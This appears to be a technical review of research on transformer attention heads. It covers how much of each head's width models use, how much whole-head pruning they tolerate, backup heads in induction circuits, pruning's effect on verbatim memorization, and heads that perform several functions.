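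Finding out how many of a query's dimensions encode the condition requires taking the head's matrices apart, because replacing the whole query doesn't show this. Several researchers use singular vectors to do so, and Yamagiwa and colleagues review two examples. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) traced how heads pass information to each other through a small number of singular directions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed QK and OV circuits and analyzed several functions of the same component in terms of individual singular directions. If different functions occupy different directions, a head can need only a few directions for each task but most of its width overall.

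### Weak directions can matter

Deleting a head's weak directions is the most direct test of whether it needs them. Qasim and colleagues reduced the key and value projections of SmolLM2-135M from rank 64 to rank 32, without further training. The 32 strongest directions held more than 95% of the energy, and 32 is well above the average effective rank of 21, but only 15% of the tokens the reduced model generated matched the original's. Below rank 15, the output was essentially random. Qwen2.5-0.5B degraded similarly.

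Matching tokens is a strict standard, because one different word can lead to a different but equally good text. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence also shows real damage at rank 32. It measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the original ones, and it rose from 0.0005 at full rank to 10.9 at rank 32.

A rough calculation shows how 5% of the energy can matter so much. If the inputs are spread evenly, removing 5% of a QK circuit's energy changes each score by about √0.05, or 22%, of its typical size. If a head's scores have a standard deviation of 3, the typical error is 0.67. Since e^0.67 is about 2, an error of that size can double or halve a token's weight before the softmax normalizes it. The errors also carry forward through SmolLM2-135M's 30 layers.

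The experiment is a limited test of head width. It changed values as well as keys, so the damage may not come from the QK circuits whose effective rank Qasim and colleagues had measured. It also reduced every head to the same rank, although some heads use many more directions than others. Qasim and colleagues conclude that this kind of compression is best reserved for the few heads with an effective rank near 1.

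There is also indirect evidence that weak directions carry useful information. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared ways of telling from the weights alone which heads work together. Elhage and colleagues' older Composition Score gives strong directions more influence, while the Projection Kernel measures how much the 64-dimensional subspaces of two heads overlap and ignores the singular values. The comparison used 36 heads in GPT-2 small that take part in a well-studied task, working out who receives something in a sentence with two names.

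Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by each measure and scored the rankings by how well they picked out the 36 heads, with 1 as a perfect score. The Projection Kernel scored 0.395 on average and the Composition Score 0.265. A simpler version of the Composition Score, which compares the same matrices as the Projection Kernel, scored 0.303. Discarding all information about strength therefore improved the average score, which suggests that the weak directions are not just noise. But for connections from one head's output to another's values, the simpler Composition Score did slightly better, with 0.305 compared with the Projection Kernel's 0.289.

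### Truncating a trained model and training a narrow one

A trained model has adapted to its width, so its collapse after truncation doesn't prove that it had to be trained at that width. A model trained with narrower heads might fit the same information into fewer dimensions. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained models from scratch with queries and keys of half the usual width and the same number of heads, and compared them with full-width models and two other ways of reducing the dimensions in use. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

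| Version | GPT-2, 124M parameters | GPT-2, 350M parameters | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full width (64 in GPT-2, 128 in Qwen3) | 17.29 | 15.03 | 4.66 |
| Half width | 20.70 | 19.89 | 6.03 |
| Low-rank projection with fine-tuning | 19.89 | – | 5.50 |
| Full width, few active entries per token | 18.17 | 16.78 | 4.81 |

Halving the head width raised the perplexity of Qwen3-0.6B from 4.66 to 6.03, an increase in loss of about 0.26. Average accuracy on five tests with short texts fell from 39.4% to 35.1%. If the heads had left two-thirds of their width idle, halving it should have had almost no effect. The effect is surprisingly large given how little translation quality fell when Vaswani and colleagues narrowed the keys even more. However, the tasks and models are very different, and Xie and colleagues also added linear projections around the attention step in the half-width models, which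 may have affected training. Their figures are therefore good evidence that the width was useful in these models, but not a reliable estimate of how much narrower heads reduce performance in general.

The low-rank version uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to choose a smaller set of dimensions, and then fine-tunes the projection. Xie and colleagues don't state its rank alongside the results, but it runs at nearly the same speed as the half-width version. It has lower perplexity than that version in both models they tested. This may be because extra width helps a model find good directions during training, even if it can do without some of them later. The additional training may also have helped, so the comparison isn't decisive.

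The last row of the table is the most informative about how heads use their width. In Xie and colleagues' *Sparse Feature Attention*, queries and keys keep their full width, but each token sets all except its largest entries to zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, each token keeps its own 16 of 128 entries. A score depends only on entries that both the query and the key have kept. If tokens chose their entries evenly and independently, a query and a key would share only 16 × 16 / 128 = 2 on average.

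An eighth of the head's width can be enough for each token, but a model that permanently loses half the width does much worse. These results are consistent if different tokens need different dimensions. For the same reason, even fewer dimensions per token can be enough for an easy task. Xie and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models to find one target token in a long row of "#" characters. With only 2 of 64 entries active per token, accuracy at a length of about 8,000 tokens was 98%, versus 95% for ordinary attention.

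Xie and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3 models already trained with ordinary attention. Suddenly dropping most entries erased almost all of what the models had learned about where to attend, so they trained the models on other math problems before the target task and added a penalty that kept each head's output close to the original. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the 0.6B model then reached 61.5%, compared with 63.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the 8B model reached 88.0%, compared with 89.1%. Both methods were nearly equally accurate at finding a hidden fact in texts of up to 32,768 tokens.

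This is very different from the collapse that Qasim and colleagues observed. Xie and colleagues retrained their models and selected which dimensions to keep for each token, instead of deleting the same ones for all tokens. Either change could explain the difference, and the low-rank results suggest that both matter. A model that loses fixed directions still works after fine-tuning, but its perplexity is higher than when dimensions are selected for each token from the full width.

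## What does removing heads show about capacity?

Removing whole heads is a cruder test than deleting dimensions within them, but it has a longer history. Researchers have repeatedly found that a trained model can lose many of its heads, sometimes more than half, with little drop in performance on a particular benchmark. Some of the removed heads have backups, and others support abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure, so these results don't establish that much of the attention capacity is idle. They also don't show that heads are wider than necessary, because the remaining heads keep their full width.

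### Three ways to remove heads

The simplest method is to ablate one head at a time. Each head's contribution to the layer is multiplied by a factor ξ_h, normally 1. Setting one factor to 0 removes that head, and the resulting drop in performance is an estimate of its importance. This estimate can be too high if the head also adds a constant to every token's representation and later layers depend on that constant, because zeroing the output removes it too. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant and removes only the part that varies with the text.

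To remove many heads, one has to choose among an enormous number of combinations. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used a greedy procedure that removes the heads with the lowest importance scores first. The score is

I_h = E |∂L / ∂ξ_h|

where L is the model's loss on a text and E is the average over many texts. It measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the head's factor. Without the absolute value, a head that helps on some texts and hurts on others could score close to zero. The scores are cheap to compute because one forward and one backward pass through the model gives the derivatives for all heads.

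This score rates each head while the others are still in place. If two heads do the same job, both may get low scores, and the procedure may remove both even though one is needed.

A third method learns which heads to remove. Every head gets a gate, and an optimizer adjusts all the gates together to minimize the loss plus a penalty for each open gate. Because the gates are adjusted together, the method can keep one of two duplicate heads. A gate that is either open or closed has no useful gradient, so optimization requires a smooth substitute. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) used random gates and a smooth approximation of the L0 penalty, which counts the nonzero gates.

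### The first results

Michel and colleagues removed heads from two models without retraining them. One was the large English–French version of the original transformer, which has six encoder layers to process the source sentence and six decoder layers to generate the translation, with 16 heads in each attention layer. The other was BERT-base, with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had fine-tuned on MNLI.

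The first experiment removed each of the encoder's 96 heads in turn. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and half of those raised it. The most harmful removal lowered the score by 0.53 points from a baseline of 36.05.

Next, they reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. In BERT, this never lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point, and none of the drops was statistically significant. Most layers of the translation model also needed only one head. But in the last decoder layer, keeping only one of the heads that attend to the source sentence lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

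The models tolerated much less pruning when Michel and colleagues removed heads from all layers at once. The translation model could lose up to 20% of its heads and BERT up to 40% without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. The limit also varied by task. BERT could lose about 50% of its heads on tests of grammatical acceptability and paraphrase, and 60% on a test of sentiment in movie reviews.

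Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads (79%) in an English–Russian translation model, and it lost only 0.15 BLEU. When Michel and colleagues kept only 20% of the encoder heads in their model, its score fell by about six BLEU points, to around 30. The models and languages differ, so the method may not explain the whole gap, but the learned gates used by Voita and colleagues can account for combinations of heads, while the ranking used by Michel and colleagues cannot. The heads that Voita and colleagues could remove only at the end had recognizable roles, such as attending to neighboring words, grammatically related words or rare words.

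### Choosing heads that complement each other

In *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026) tried to avoid keeping several heads that do the same thing. They described each head by how its attention patterns differ between the classes of a classification task, grouped heads with similar descriptions, and kept the most important head in each group. They set the number of groups automatically, at the point where adding more brought little further benefit. They then fine-tuned the pruned model for three epochs.

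The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on SST-5, a test of sorting movie reviews into five grades of sentiment. The share of heads kept is in parentheses.

| Model and test | All heads | Moderate pruning | Heavy pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SST-5 | 56.8% | 55.5% (47%) | 53.3% (15%) |
| BERT-base, SST-5 | 53.6% | 52.7% (48%) | 51.0% (18%) |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 86.5% | 85.9% (46%) | 84.0% (15%) |
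| BERT-base, MNLI | 84.2% | 83.0% (47%) | 81.8% (19%) |

Removing more than 80% of the heads therefore lowered scores by 2.4 to 3.5 points, a small loss for such heavy pruning. Fine-tuning was probably essential. On MNLI, two competing methods that did not fine-tune the heavily pruned BERT-large after pruning reached only 48.8% and 57.8%. A method that trained the weights and the gates together reached 84.5%, slightly more than the complementary selection, so the experiment doesn't show that complementary heads are the reason for the good results.

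In one run of moderate pruning on BERT-base, the complementary selection and the jointly trained gates each kept 69 of the 144 heads. They had 36 heads in common, while two random choices of 69 would share about 33 on average. Yet the two methods' average accuracies on SST-5 were only 1.7 points apart. Under heavy pruning, they agreed on 11 of 26 heads, compared with about 5 expected by chance, and their accuracies differed by 2.6 points. With retraining, the task doesn't seem to require one particular set of heads.

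### Pruning and verbatim memory

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) applied learned gates to larger language models and kept all other weights frozen. The training objective penalizes open gates and any increase in loss above the full model's. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, training closed the gates on 729 of 1,200 heads. Perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of heads at random raised perplexity to 146.82, so the choice of heads matters a great deal.

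Pruning heads also reduced how much of their training data the models could recite. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. In GPT-2-XL, the number of memorized sequences fell by 91.5%, from 5,540 to 473. Two Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, lost 37–39% of their heads and more than 80% of their memorized sequences, while their perplexity on WikiText improved slightly.

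The result fits the theorem of Mahdavi and colleagues, in which the number of examples a layer can memorize grows with the number of heads. But the measure counts a continuation only if all 32 tokens match the original. If each token independently had a 93% chance of matching, only about a tenth of the continuations would count. The headline figure could therefore greatly overstate how much the predictions changed. The test also started from sequences that the full model reproduces, so any change to the model could only lower the count.

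Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro propose an explanation based on concentrated attention. On memorized text, heads more often put nearly all their attention weight on one token, and different heads more often focus on the same token. Pruning weakened both tendencies. It also made the model's next-token predictions less certain, but mainly on memorized text. They describe this evidence as correlational because they did not directly change the concentration of attention to test whether recitation would stop.

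Random pruning also lowered recitation, but it ruined the model's predictions. For GPT-2-XL, the reported recitation counts after random pruning are identical in two experiments, one that removed 729 heads and one that removed 558, which suggests an error in at least one of them. The perplexity comparison does not depend on these counts.

### Four explanations for removable heads

There are at least four reasons why a model might lose heads without an obvious drop in performance, and they predict different things.

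| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Unused capacity | Removing the heads costs nothing on any test, whether one removes them singly or together. |
| Duplicate or backup heads | Each removal costs little by itself, but removing all heads that can do the job costs much more than the sum of the single losses. |
| Heads needed only during training | The finished model can do without them, but a model trained without them from the start does worse. |
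| Tests too narrow to show the loss | The loss appears on other texts or tasks. |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same model. A head may also be idle on one task and a backup on another.

### Are the removed heads idle?

The clearest case of unused capacity comes from a theoretical model. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a layer with H heads and data with a known number of hidden features, F. Greedy pruning could remove about H − F heads without a significant loss, leaving roughly one head per feature. With eight heads and five features, about three heads would be spare. This prediction depends on knowing how many features there are to learn. Nobody has a comparable count for language, so a spare head is much harder to identify in a language model.

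Heads could also be removable because they are copies of each other. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen et al., 2026) compared the outputs of the 16 heads in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. In most layers, at least one pair of heads had nearly orthogonal outputs, which point in unrelated directions. The heads in middle and late layers also tended to favor many different next words. The heads in a layer with a nearly orthogonal pair cannot all be copies, but each layer has 120 pairs, so many of its heads could still be duplicates. Two heads with different outputs could also be a head and its backup, if the backup becomes active only after the first head fails.

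It is therefore better to remove heads in groups and compare the effects. The effects of removing single heads don't sum to the effect of removing many. The 96 single-head changes in BLEU that Michel and colleagues list for the encoder sum to about +2.5. If the effects were additive, removing all of the encoder's heads would improve the translations by about 2.5 BLEU, but removing 80% of the heads lowered the score by about six points. Removing one head can look harmless because the other heads are still there.

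### A group of heads that copies text

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) tested such a group on *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated passage by copying. In the usual account, this takes two steps. A previous-token head records at each position which token came before it. An induction head then finds a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the current token is "Harry", the induction head predicts "Potter".

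Wang used only the weights of GPT-2 small to group its heads by how strongly one head's output directions align with another's input directions. One group of 30 heads contained the five heads with the clearest induction behavior. He then replaced the outputs of various heads with their averages and gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same tokens again. Since random tokens are unpredictable, the drop in loss from the first pass through the sequence to the second measures how well the model copies.

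The table gives the percentage of this drop that disappeared when he ablated different sets of heads. Values above 100% mean that repeated tokens became harder to predict than new ones.

| Model | Heads in group | Five best-known induction heads | Group without those five | Whole group | Random heads outside the group, same number as the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
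| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

Removing the five best-known heads from GPT-2 small left 39% of its copying ability, while removing the whole group left only 5%. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five heads had almost no effect. A researcher who tested only these heads might wrongly conclude that they are useless for copying, because other heads can do much of the same copying.

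Such interactions can be large in GPT-2 small. Removing only the main previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the copying ability, and removing only the other 24 heads in the group destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, far more than the 15.4% sum of the two separate losses. One would expect this if some of the 24 heads can replace the previous-token head.

Not all heads in the group are backups, though. Removing the five induction heads and the other 25 separately causes losses that add up to 133.7%, well over the 94.7% lost when all 30 are removed together. If the two sets were backups for each other, the separate losses would be small and the joint loss large. The sum may be higher because some of the 25 heads carry out the first step of copying and the five carry out the second, so removing either step disables the same process.

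The evidence from other models is uneven. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing 32 random heads destroyed most of the copying ability, so the result is little evidence about the chosen group. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so it is a large part of the model rather than a specific mechanism. When Wang chose control heads from the same layers as this group, half of them had to come from the group itself, and removing them destroyed 90.5% of the copying ability. The two smaller GPT-2 models provide the best evidence.

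Backup heads also make a head's importance harder to measure. To limit this problem, Tan and colleagues hold the outputs of all later attention heads fixed while they disturb one head, so the later heads cannot compensate. They still warn that backups can make a head look less important than it is, and they rely on the set of important heads rather than their exact ranking.

### Are some heads needed only for training?

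Michel and colleagues repeated their greedy pruning at different points in the training of a smaller German–English model. In the first two epochs, performance fell roughly in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of the heads' importance scores. From the tenth epoch on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and still keep 85–90% of its original BLEU score. Heads therefore become less equal in importance during training.

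This could mean that the model needs many heads while it learns and fewer afterwards. That would fit the hypothesis of Baherwani and colleagues that each head searches separately for a useful attention pattern, so that once one head finds it, the unsuccessful heads are no longer needed. But unused capacity would produce the same trend, because no head has learned much early in training, and later only some heads have learned useful functions.

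Training a new model from scratch with only as many heads as survived pruning, in the same layers, would distinguish these explanations. If it matched the pruned model, the extra heads would not have been necessary for training. If it did worse, the extra heads probably help the model learn, even though they can be removed afterward. Fine-tuning a pruned model cannot replace this test, because its weights were first learned with all the heads present.

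### What ordinary tests miss

There is stronger evidence that common tests miss lost abilities. Removing the five induction heads from GPT-2 small cut its copying ability by 61% but raised its loss on ordinary text by only 0.09, or about 9% in perplexity. The memorization results are more extreme: perplexity improved while the models lost most of their ability to recite training data. Losing that ability may be welcome for privacy, but it still means that the removed heads did something.

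Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the gates selected different heads than they had for WikiText. A head that is redundant for Wikipedia articles may therefore be useful for other text. They report each pruned model's predictive performance only on the benchmark used to prune it. The improvement in perplexity may partly reflect adaptation to WikiText, because the gates were trained on other text from the same collection.

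Tan and colleagues usefully compare tests, although they replaced heads instead of removing them. They converted most of the heads in Qwen3-1.7B to linear attention, which uses fewer computing resources by compressing earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, and then trained the model further. A quarter of the heads kept ordinary attention. In one version, these were the heads most important for retrieval and general ability, and in the other they were chosen at random. The third row of the table shows the results when only a tenth of the heads, again the most important ones, kept ordinary attention.

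| Heads with ordinary attention | Finding one hidden item | Harder knowledge, reasoning, math and coding tests | Easier language and common-sense tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important 25% | 98.7 | 31.7 | 62.7 |
| Random 25% | 59.4 | 26.2 | 62.4 |
| Most important 10% | 89.1 | 26.0 | 62.7 |

The three models score almost the same on the easier tests (last column), so those tests alone would make the choice of heads seem unimportant. But choosing heads at random lowered the retrieval score by 39 points. Part of that drop may have occurred because random selection also left some layers without any ordinary attention.

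The same study found that only 29 of the model's 448 heads, or 6.5%, had a substantial effect on retrieval when disturbed one at a time. Disabling the top few almost eliminated the model's ability to find hidden items, while disabling random heads did much less harm. But performance still fell when only the most important 10% of heads kept ordinary attention. Tan and colleagues suggest that their importance scores may be incomplete, or that their architecture and training may not work well with so few ordinary heads.

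There is some evidence that a head's importance carries over between similar tests. Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured the effects on text from two domains. The effects in the two domains had a correlation above 0.5 for both translation and MNLI. However, the task stayed the same in each comparison, so this doesn't show that a head unimportant for translation or inference would be unimportant for copying or retrieval.

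The experiments are good evidence for backup heads and for losses that ordinary tests miss, because in both cases researchers removed or replaced heads and observed the predicted effect. Unused capacity is harder to establish because it is a claim about every possible task, and a benchmark can only show that the heads were unnecessary for the tasks it tests.

### Why pruning heads does not isolate width

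Pruning a head changes several things at once. In a layer with a model width of 768 and 12 heads of width 64, removing one head leaves 11 attention patterns instead of 12, reduces the total head width from 768 to 704, and removes 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 parameters. The remaining heads still have 64 dimensions each, so the experiment doesn't test whether a head needs all 64.

Removing heads is neither a fixed-count nor a fixed-budget comparison. If a model loses half its heads without harm, the heads together may have had too many dimensions, or several of them may have computed the same attention pattern. In the second case, each remaining head might still need its full width. A low effective rank doesn't settle the question either, because it describes how a head uses its dimensions, not whether the model needs the head.

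A better test would start with one trained model and reduce its attention parameters by the same amount in two ways.

| Version | Head count | Head width | Attention patterns | Rank ceiling per circuit | Attention parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 12 | 64 | 12 | 64 | 2.36 million |
| Half the heads removed | 6 | 64 | 6 | 64 | 1.18 million |
| Half of each head's dimensions removed | 12 | 32 | 12 | 32 | 1.18 million |

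If the narrower heads did better than the smaller number of full-width heads, the separate attention patterns would matter more for this model than the extra rank. The opposite result would mean that the rank matters more. The answer could differ by task. In theory, removing dimensions should hurt more on tasks like nearest-neighbor search, while removing heads should hurt more on tasks that need several selections or many stored relations.

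To be fair, the comparison would have to use the same kind of importance score to choose which heads and which dimensions to remove, and give both pruned models the same amount of retraining, or none. Removing dimensions makes the dot products smaller, so the attention scores may need rescaling to keep attention from becoming too diffuse. Testing queries and keys separately from values would also help.

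Learning a separate gate for each value dimension, rather than one per head, could make the choice between removing heads and narrowing them less artificial. Training would add a penalty for every open gate. Closing all 64 value gates of a head removes the head, so the optimizer could either remove whole heads or make many of them narrower. The result would show which kind of reduction harms the model's performance less on the texts used to train the gates.

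None of these pruning studies compares removing whole heads with removing dimensions from within heads. Among the work on head width, *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* comes closest, but it trained separate models instead of reducing a trained one. Tenison and colleagues removed dimensions from trained heads but did not make this comparison.

Comparing results across these studies doesn't establish whether dimensions within heads are more valuable than whole heads. Qasim and colleagues ruined the output of SmolLM2-135M by halving the rank of its keys and values, while GPT-2-XL improved on WikiText after losing 61% of its heads. But GPT-2-XL is about eleven times as large, and its gates were trained to preserve performance on WikiText, while Qasim and colleagues kept the strongest directions without checking which ones the model needed. The method of choosing what to remove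 could explain the difference, since removing 61% of GPT-2-XL's heads at random was also disastrous.

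## Do wider heads take on more functions?

The experiments so far don't establish whether wider heads take on more functions. Many trained heads perform several unrelated functions, even at a width of only 64. Wider heads may take on more functions because they have room for them, but the results fit at least as well with the explanation that heads take on several functions when there are too few heads. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to widen heads while keeping their number fixed and count the functions each head performs, which none of these experiments does.

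### The argument from spare room

The argument that wider heads take on more functions has three premises. Wider heads have a higher rank ceiling. A single function needs only a few directions, which leaves most of a wide head free. Training fills the free directions, since nothing in gradient descent keeps them empty when another function would fit in the head and lower the loss.

The rank ceiling is a mathematical fact, but the premise about directions is plausible only for some functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), an Anthropic paper about a tool for studying attention heads, raises the possibility that most functions need only two to six directions, but also that some need nearly the full width.

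The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training uses a wider head's extra capacity for more functions, because a new function could also go into a different head. Suppose a layer performs 24 functions, each in a single head. With 12 heads, the average is two functions per head, whatever the width. Widening all 12 heads raises this average only if the layer learns more functions or repeats some of them in several heads.

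Widening heads could even lower the average number of functions per head. If a layer's 12 heads perform 24 functions and are so narrow that each function needs two heads, each head contributes to four functions on average. If the heads are widened so that each function needs only one, the average falls to two.

### One softmax for every function

The counter-argument is that a head's single attention pattern, not its width, limits how many functions it can take on. All of a head's functions share one softmax, however wide the head is, so two functions active at the same token compete for the same attention weight.

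For example, suppose a text has 100 tokens, and a function gives its target a score of 6 and all other tokens a score of 0. Alone, it puts 80% of the attention on its target. If a second function in the same head also gives a different target a score of 6, each target gets only 45%. If the second function's score is 8, its target gets 86% and the first function's target gets 12%. Extra width doesn't prevent this, because the softmax receives only the final scores.

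On this view, functions share a head only when there are too few heads for each function to have its own softmax. Functions that are never active at the same token can share most easily. Competition between functions can sometimes be useful. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. They have not yet studied how often this happens.

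The two explanations make different predictions:

| Change to the model | If spare width attracts functions | If a shortage of heads forces sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Wider heads, same number of heads | More functions per head | About the same |
| Wider heads, fixed budget, so fewer heads | More functions per head | More functions per head |
| More heads of the same width | About the same | Fewer functions per head |

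A fixed-budget comparison can't distinguish between them, because both predict more functions in the wider heads.

### Heads with several functions

Both explanations assume that some heads have more than one function, and there is good evidence for this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) cites a head in a small four-layer transformer whose function depends on context. On code, the head sometimes attends to the previous few tokens, sometimes continues a repeated passage by induction, and sometimes attends from an indented new line to an earlier line with a deeper indent.

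The researchers who discovered this head tested whether the model needs all three behaviors. They wrote prompts for each one and, at the position where the behavior should occur, forced the head to attend to the first token of the text instead. The share of prompts where the model's top prediction was correct fell from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation, and from 100% to 80% for attention to previous tokens. For attention to previous tokens, the average probability of the correct token also fell, from 0.87 to 0.40. The researchers suspect that training favors this kind of reuse because it saves parameters, but they did not test this.

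One example doesn't show how common such heads are, so *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examines all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, stands for one recognizable thing, such as "the next token is 'board', because 'board' followed this word earlier".

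Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all 12 heads, joined end to end before the output matrix. Each feature is then a vector with 12 slices of 64 entries, one slice per head. They measured how much of feature i belongs to head k by the length of the head's slice, divided by the summed lengths of all slices:

share of head k = ‖d_{i,k}‖ / Σ_j ‖d_{i,j}‖

For each head, they inspected the ten features with the largest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

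Kissane and colleagues then checked one head without using the autoencoder. The top features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps complete the random-looking strings at the end of web links. They wrote test prompts for both tasks and ablated each head in the layer in turn. Ablating head 2 raised the loss most on both tasks, which is strong evidence that it has two unrelated functions.

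The 90% figure is less certain because the test for a single function was strict. About 80% of a random sample of features across the layers of GPT-2 small were interpretable. If each of a head's top ten features had the same chance of being interpretable, independently of the others, and uninterpretable features counted as unrelated, a head with only one function would pass the test about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). That is close to the share of heads that did pass. A head's top features may be more interpretable than a random sample, so this calculation does not estimate the error, but it shows that failing the test is weak evidence that a particular head has more than one function.

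The result also depends on how broadly one defines a function. Eight more heads had only one or two features that didn't fit, and the features of another four fell into exactly two groups. One head had ten features that each tracked the topic of the text. The annotator counted it as having several functions because some of the topics were unrelated, but one could also call it a general topic tracker. A head that passes the test may still have more than one function, because ten features are a small sample and may not include a less prominent function.

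Heads in GPT-2 small have a width of 64, which is narrow by current standards. If even half of the heads that failed the test really have several functions, a width of 64 doesn't prevent a head from taking on more than one. But without a comparison to heads of other widths, the result doesn't show whether wider heads are more likely to do so.

### A head for years, words and lines

The clearest example comes from a much larger model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Luger and colleagues examined an early-layer head that earlier research had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. The head attends from one line break to the one before, with help from heads in the previous layer that count characters. When they examined the head across a broad sample of text, they found two further behaviors.

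The model's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It does the same with long words that the tokenizer splits, such as "interpretability", where it attends from "ability" to "interpret". These two behaviors and the one involving line breaks account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues examined.

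Three behaviors that look distinct to a person might be a single operation inside the head. To check, Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. The behaviors formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. They treat this as a useful first check, not proof, because the directions along which the vectors vary most may not affect the attention scores. Nobody has yet tried the more direct test of building three heads that each perform one behavior and checking whether together they reproduce the original.

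The behaviors fit the argument about the shared softmax well. A token can't be the last three digits of a year, the end of a long word and a line break at the same time, so at most one behavior is active at any token and they never compete for attention. Sharing a head therefore has little downside, but this doesn't explain why they share one. The model may have had too few heads, or the behaviors may have ended up together because the head had spare capacity and sharing did no harm.

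This head is also not typical. Luger and colleagues chose it because its behaviors are easy to tell apart. However, they found it without much searching and expect to find more like it. They describe another head in the same model that seems to do many different things but may have one broad function.

Even a behavior that seems simple can be hard to describe exactly. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had seen no sign of this limit in the head's attention patterns on ordinary text or in their analysis of individual examples.

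### Why a head differs from a neuron

A neuron in a feed-forward layer adds one fixed direction to the token's vector, multiplied by the strength of its response. If it responds to both cats and cars, it adds the same direction in both cases, and later layers can distinguish them only by using information from other neurons. Luger and colleagues note that a neuron with several unrelated meanings therefore involves superposition by definition.

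A head can write in as many independent directions as it has dimensions. Suppose a head of width 64 uses its first 20 dimensions for one function and the next 12 for another, in its queries, keys and values. This head is polysemantic without superposition. When a token's query has nonzero entries only in the first 20 dimensions, keys for the other function get a score of zero. The two functions also write to different parts of the token's vector, so a later layer can distinguish them using only this head's output.

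Polysemantic heads can also involve superposition. Two functions that need 40 dimensions each must overlap in a head of width 64, and may interfere with each other. Each function may instead be spread over several heads, so that later layers have to combine their outputs. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether their line-width head involves superposition. But they found that after the head maps features to keys, the features closest to one about years are all about years too. This suggests that the behavior has its own directions, at least in the keys.

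Extra width could therefore make a head's functions easier to separate, even if the head takes on no new ones. Two functions that interfere in a head of width 64 could use separate directions in a head of width 128. At the other extreme, a head of width 1 is much like a neuron, because everything it writes lies along a single line.

Even when two functions use separate directions, the head still has to divide its attention between their targets if both are active at the same token. Extra width can therefore help with superposition but not with this competition for attention.

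### Two tasks and one to four heads

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, varied the number of heads in a single attention layer, a model simple enough to show what each head does. They trained it on two in-context regression tasks at once. Each input had six entries, with one task's answer depending on entries 1 to 4 and the other's on entries 3 to 6. From 40 examples, the model had to predict both answers for a new input. Every head had full width, so the rank ceiling was the same in all the models.

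Even a single task works best with two heads, because of the softmax. A head weights each example by e^s, where s measures how similar the example's input is to the new input. For small s, e^s is roughly 1 + s, and the 1 gives every example some weight regardless of similarity. Subtracting the output of a second head that uses e^(−s), roughly 1 − s, removes this unwanted 1 and leaves 2s. He and colleagues show that such a pair approximates one step of gradient descent on the examples better than a single head can.

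With two tasks, the model would therefore like to have four heads. The table shows what it learned with one to four.

| Heads | What the heads learned | Tasks per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One set of attention weights for both tasks, with more emphasis on the entries they share | 2 |
| 2 | One pair of opposite heads for both tasks | 2 |
| 3 | All three heads contribute to both tasks, with different signs and strengths | 2 |
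| 4 | A separate pair for each task, which ignores the entries that its task doesn't need | 1 |

The three-head model is a small example of attention superposition. One of its heads has a positive role in one task and a negative role in the other. The arrangement differed between training runs, but the model still came close to solving each task as if that task had its own pair of heads.

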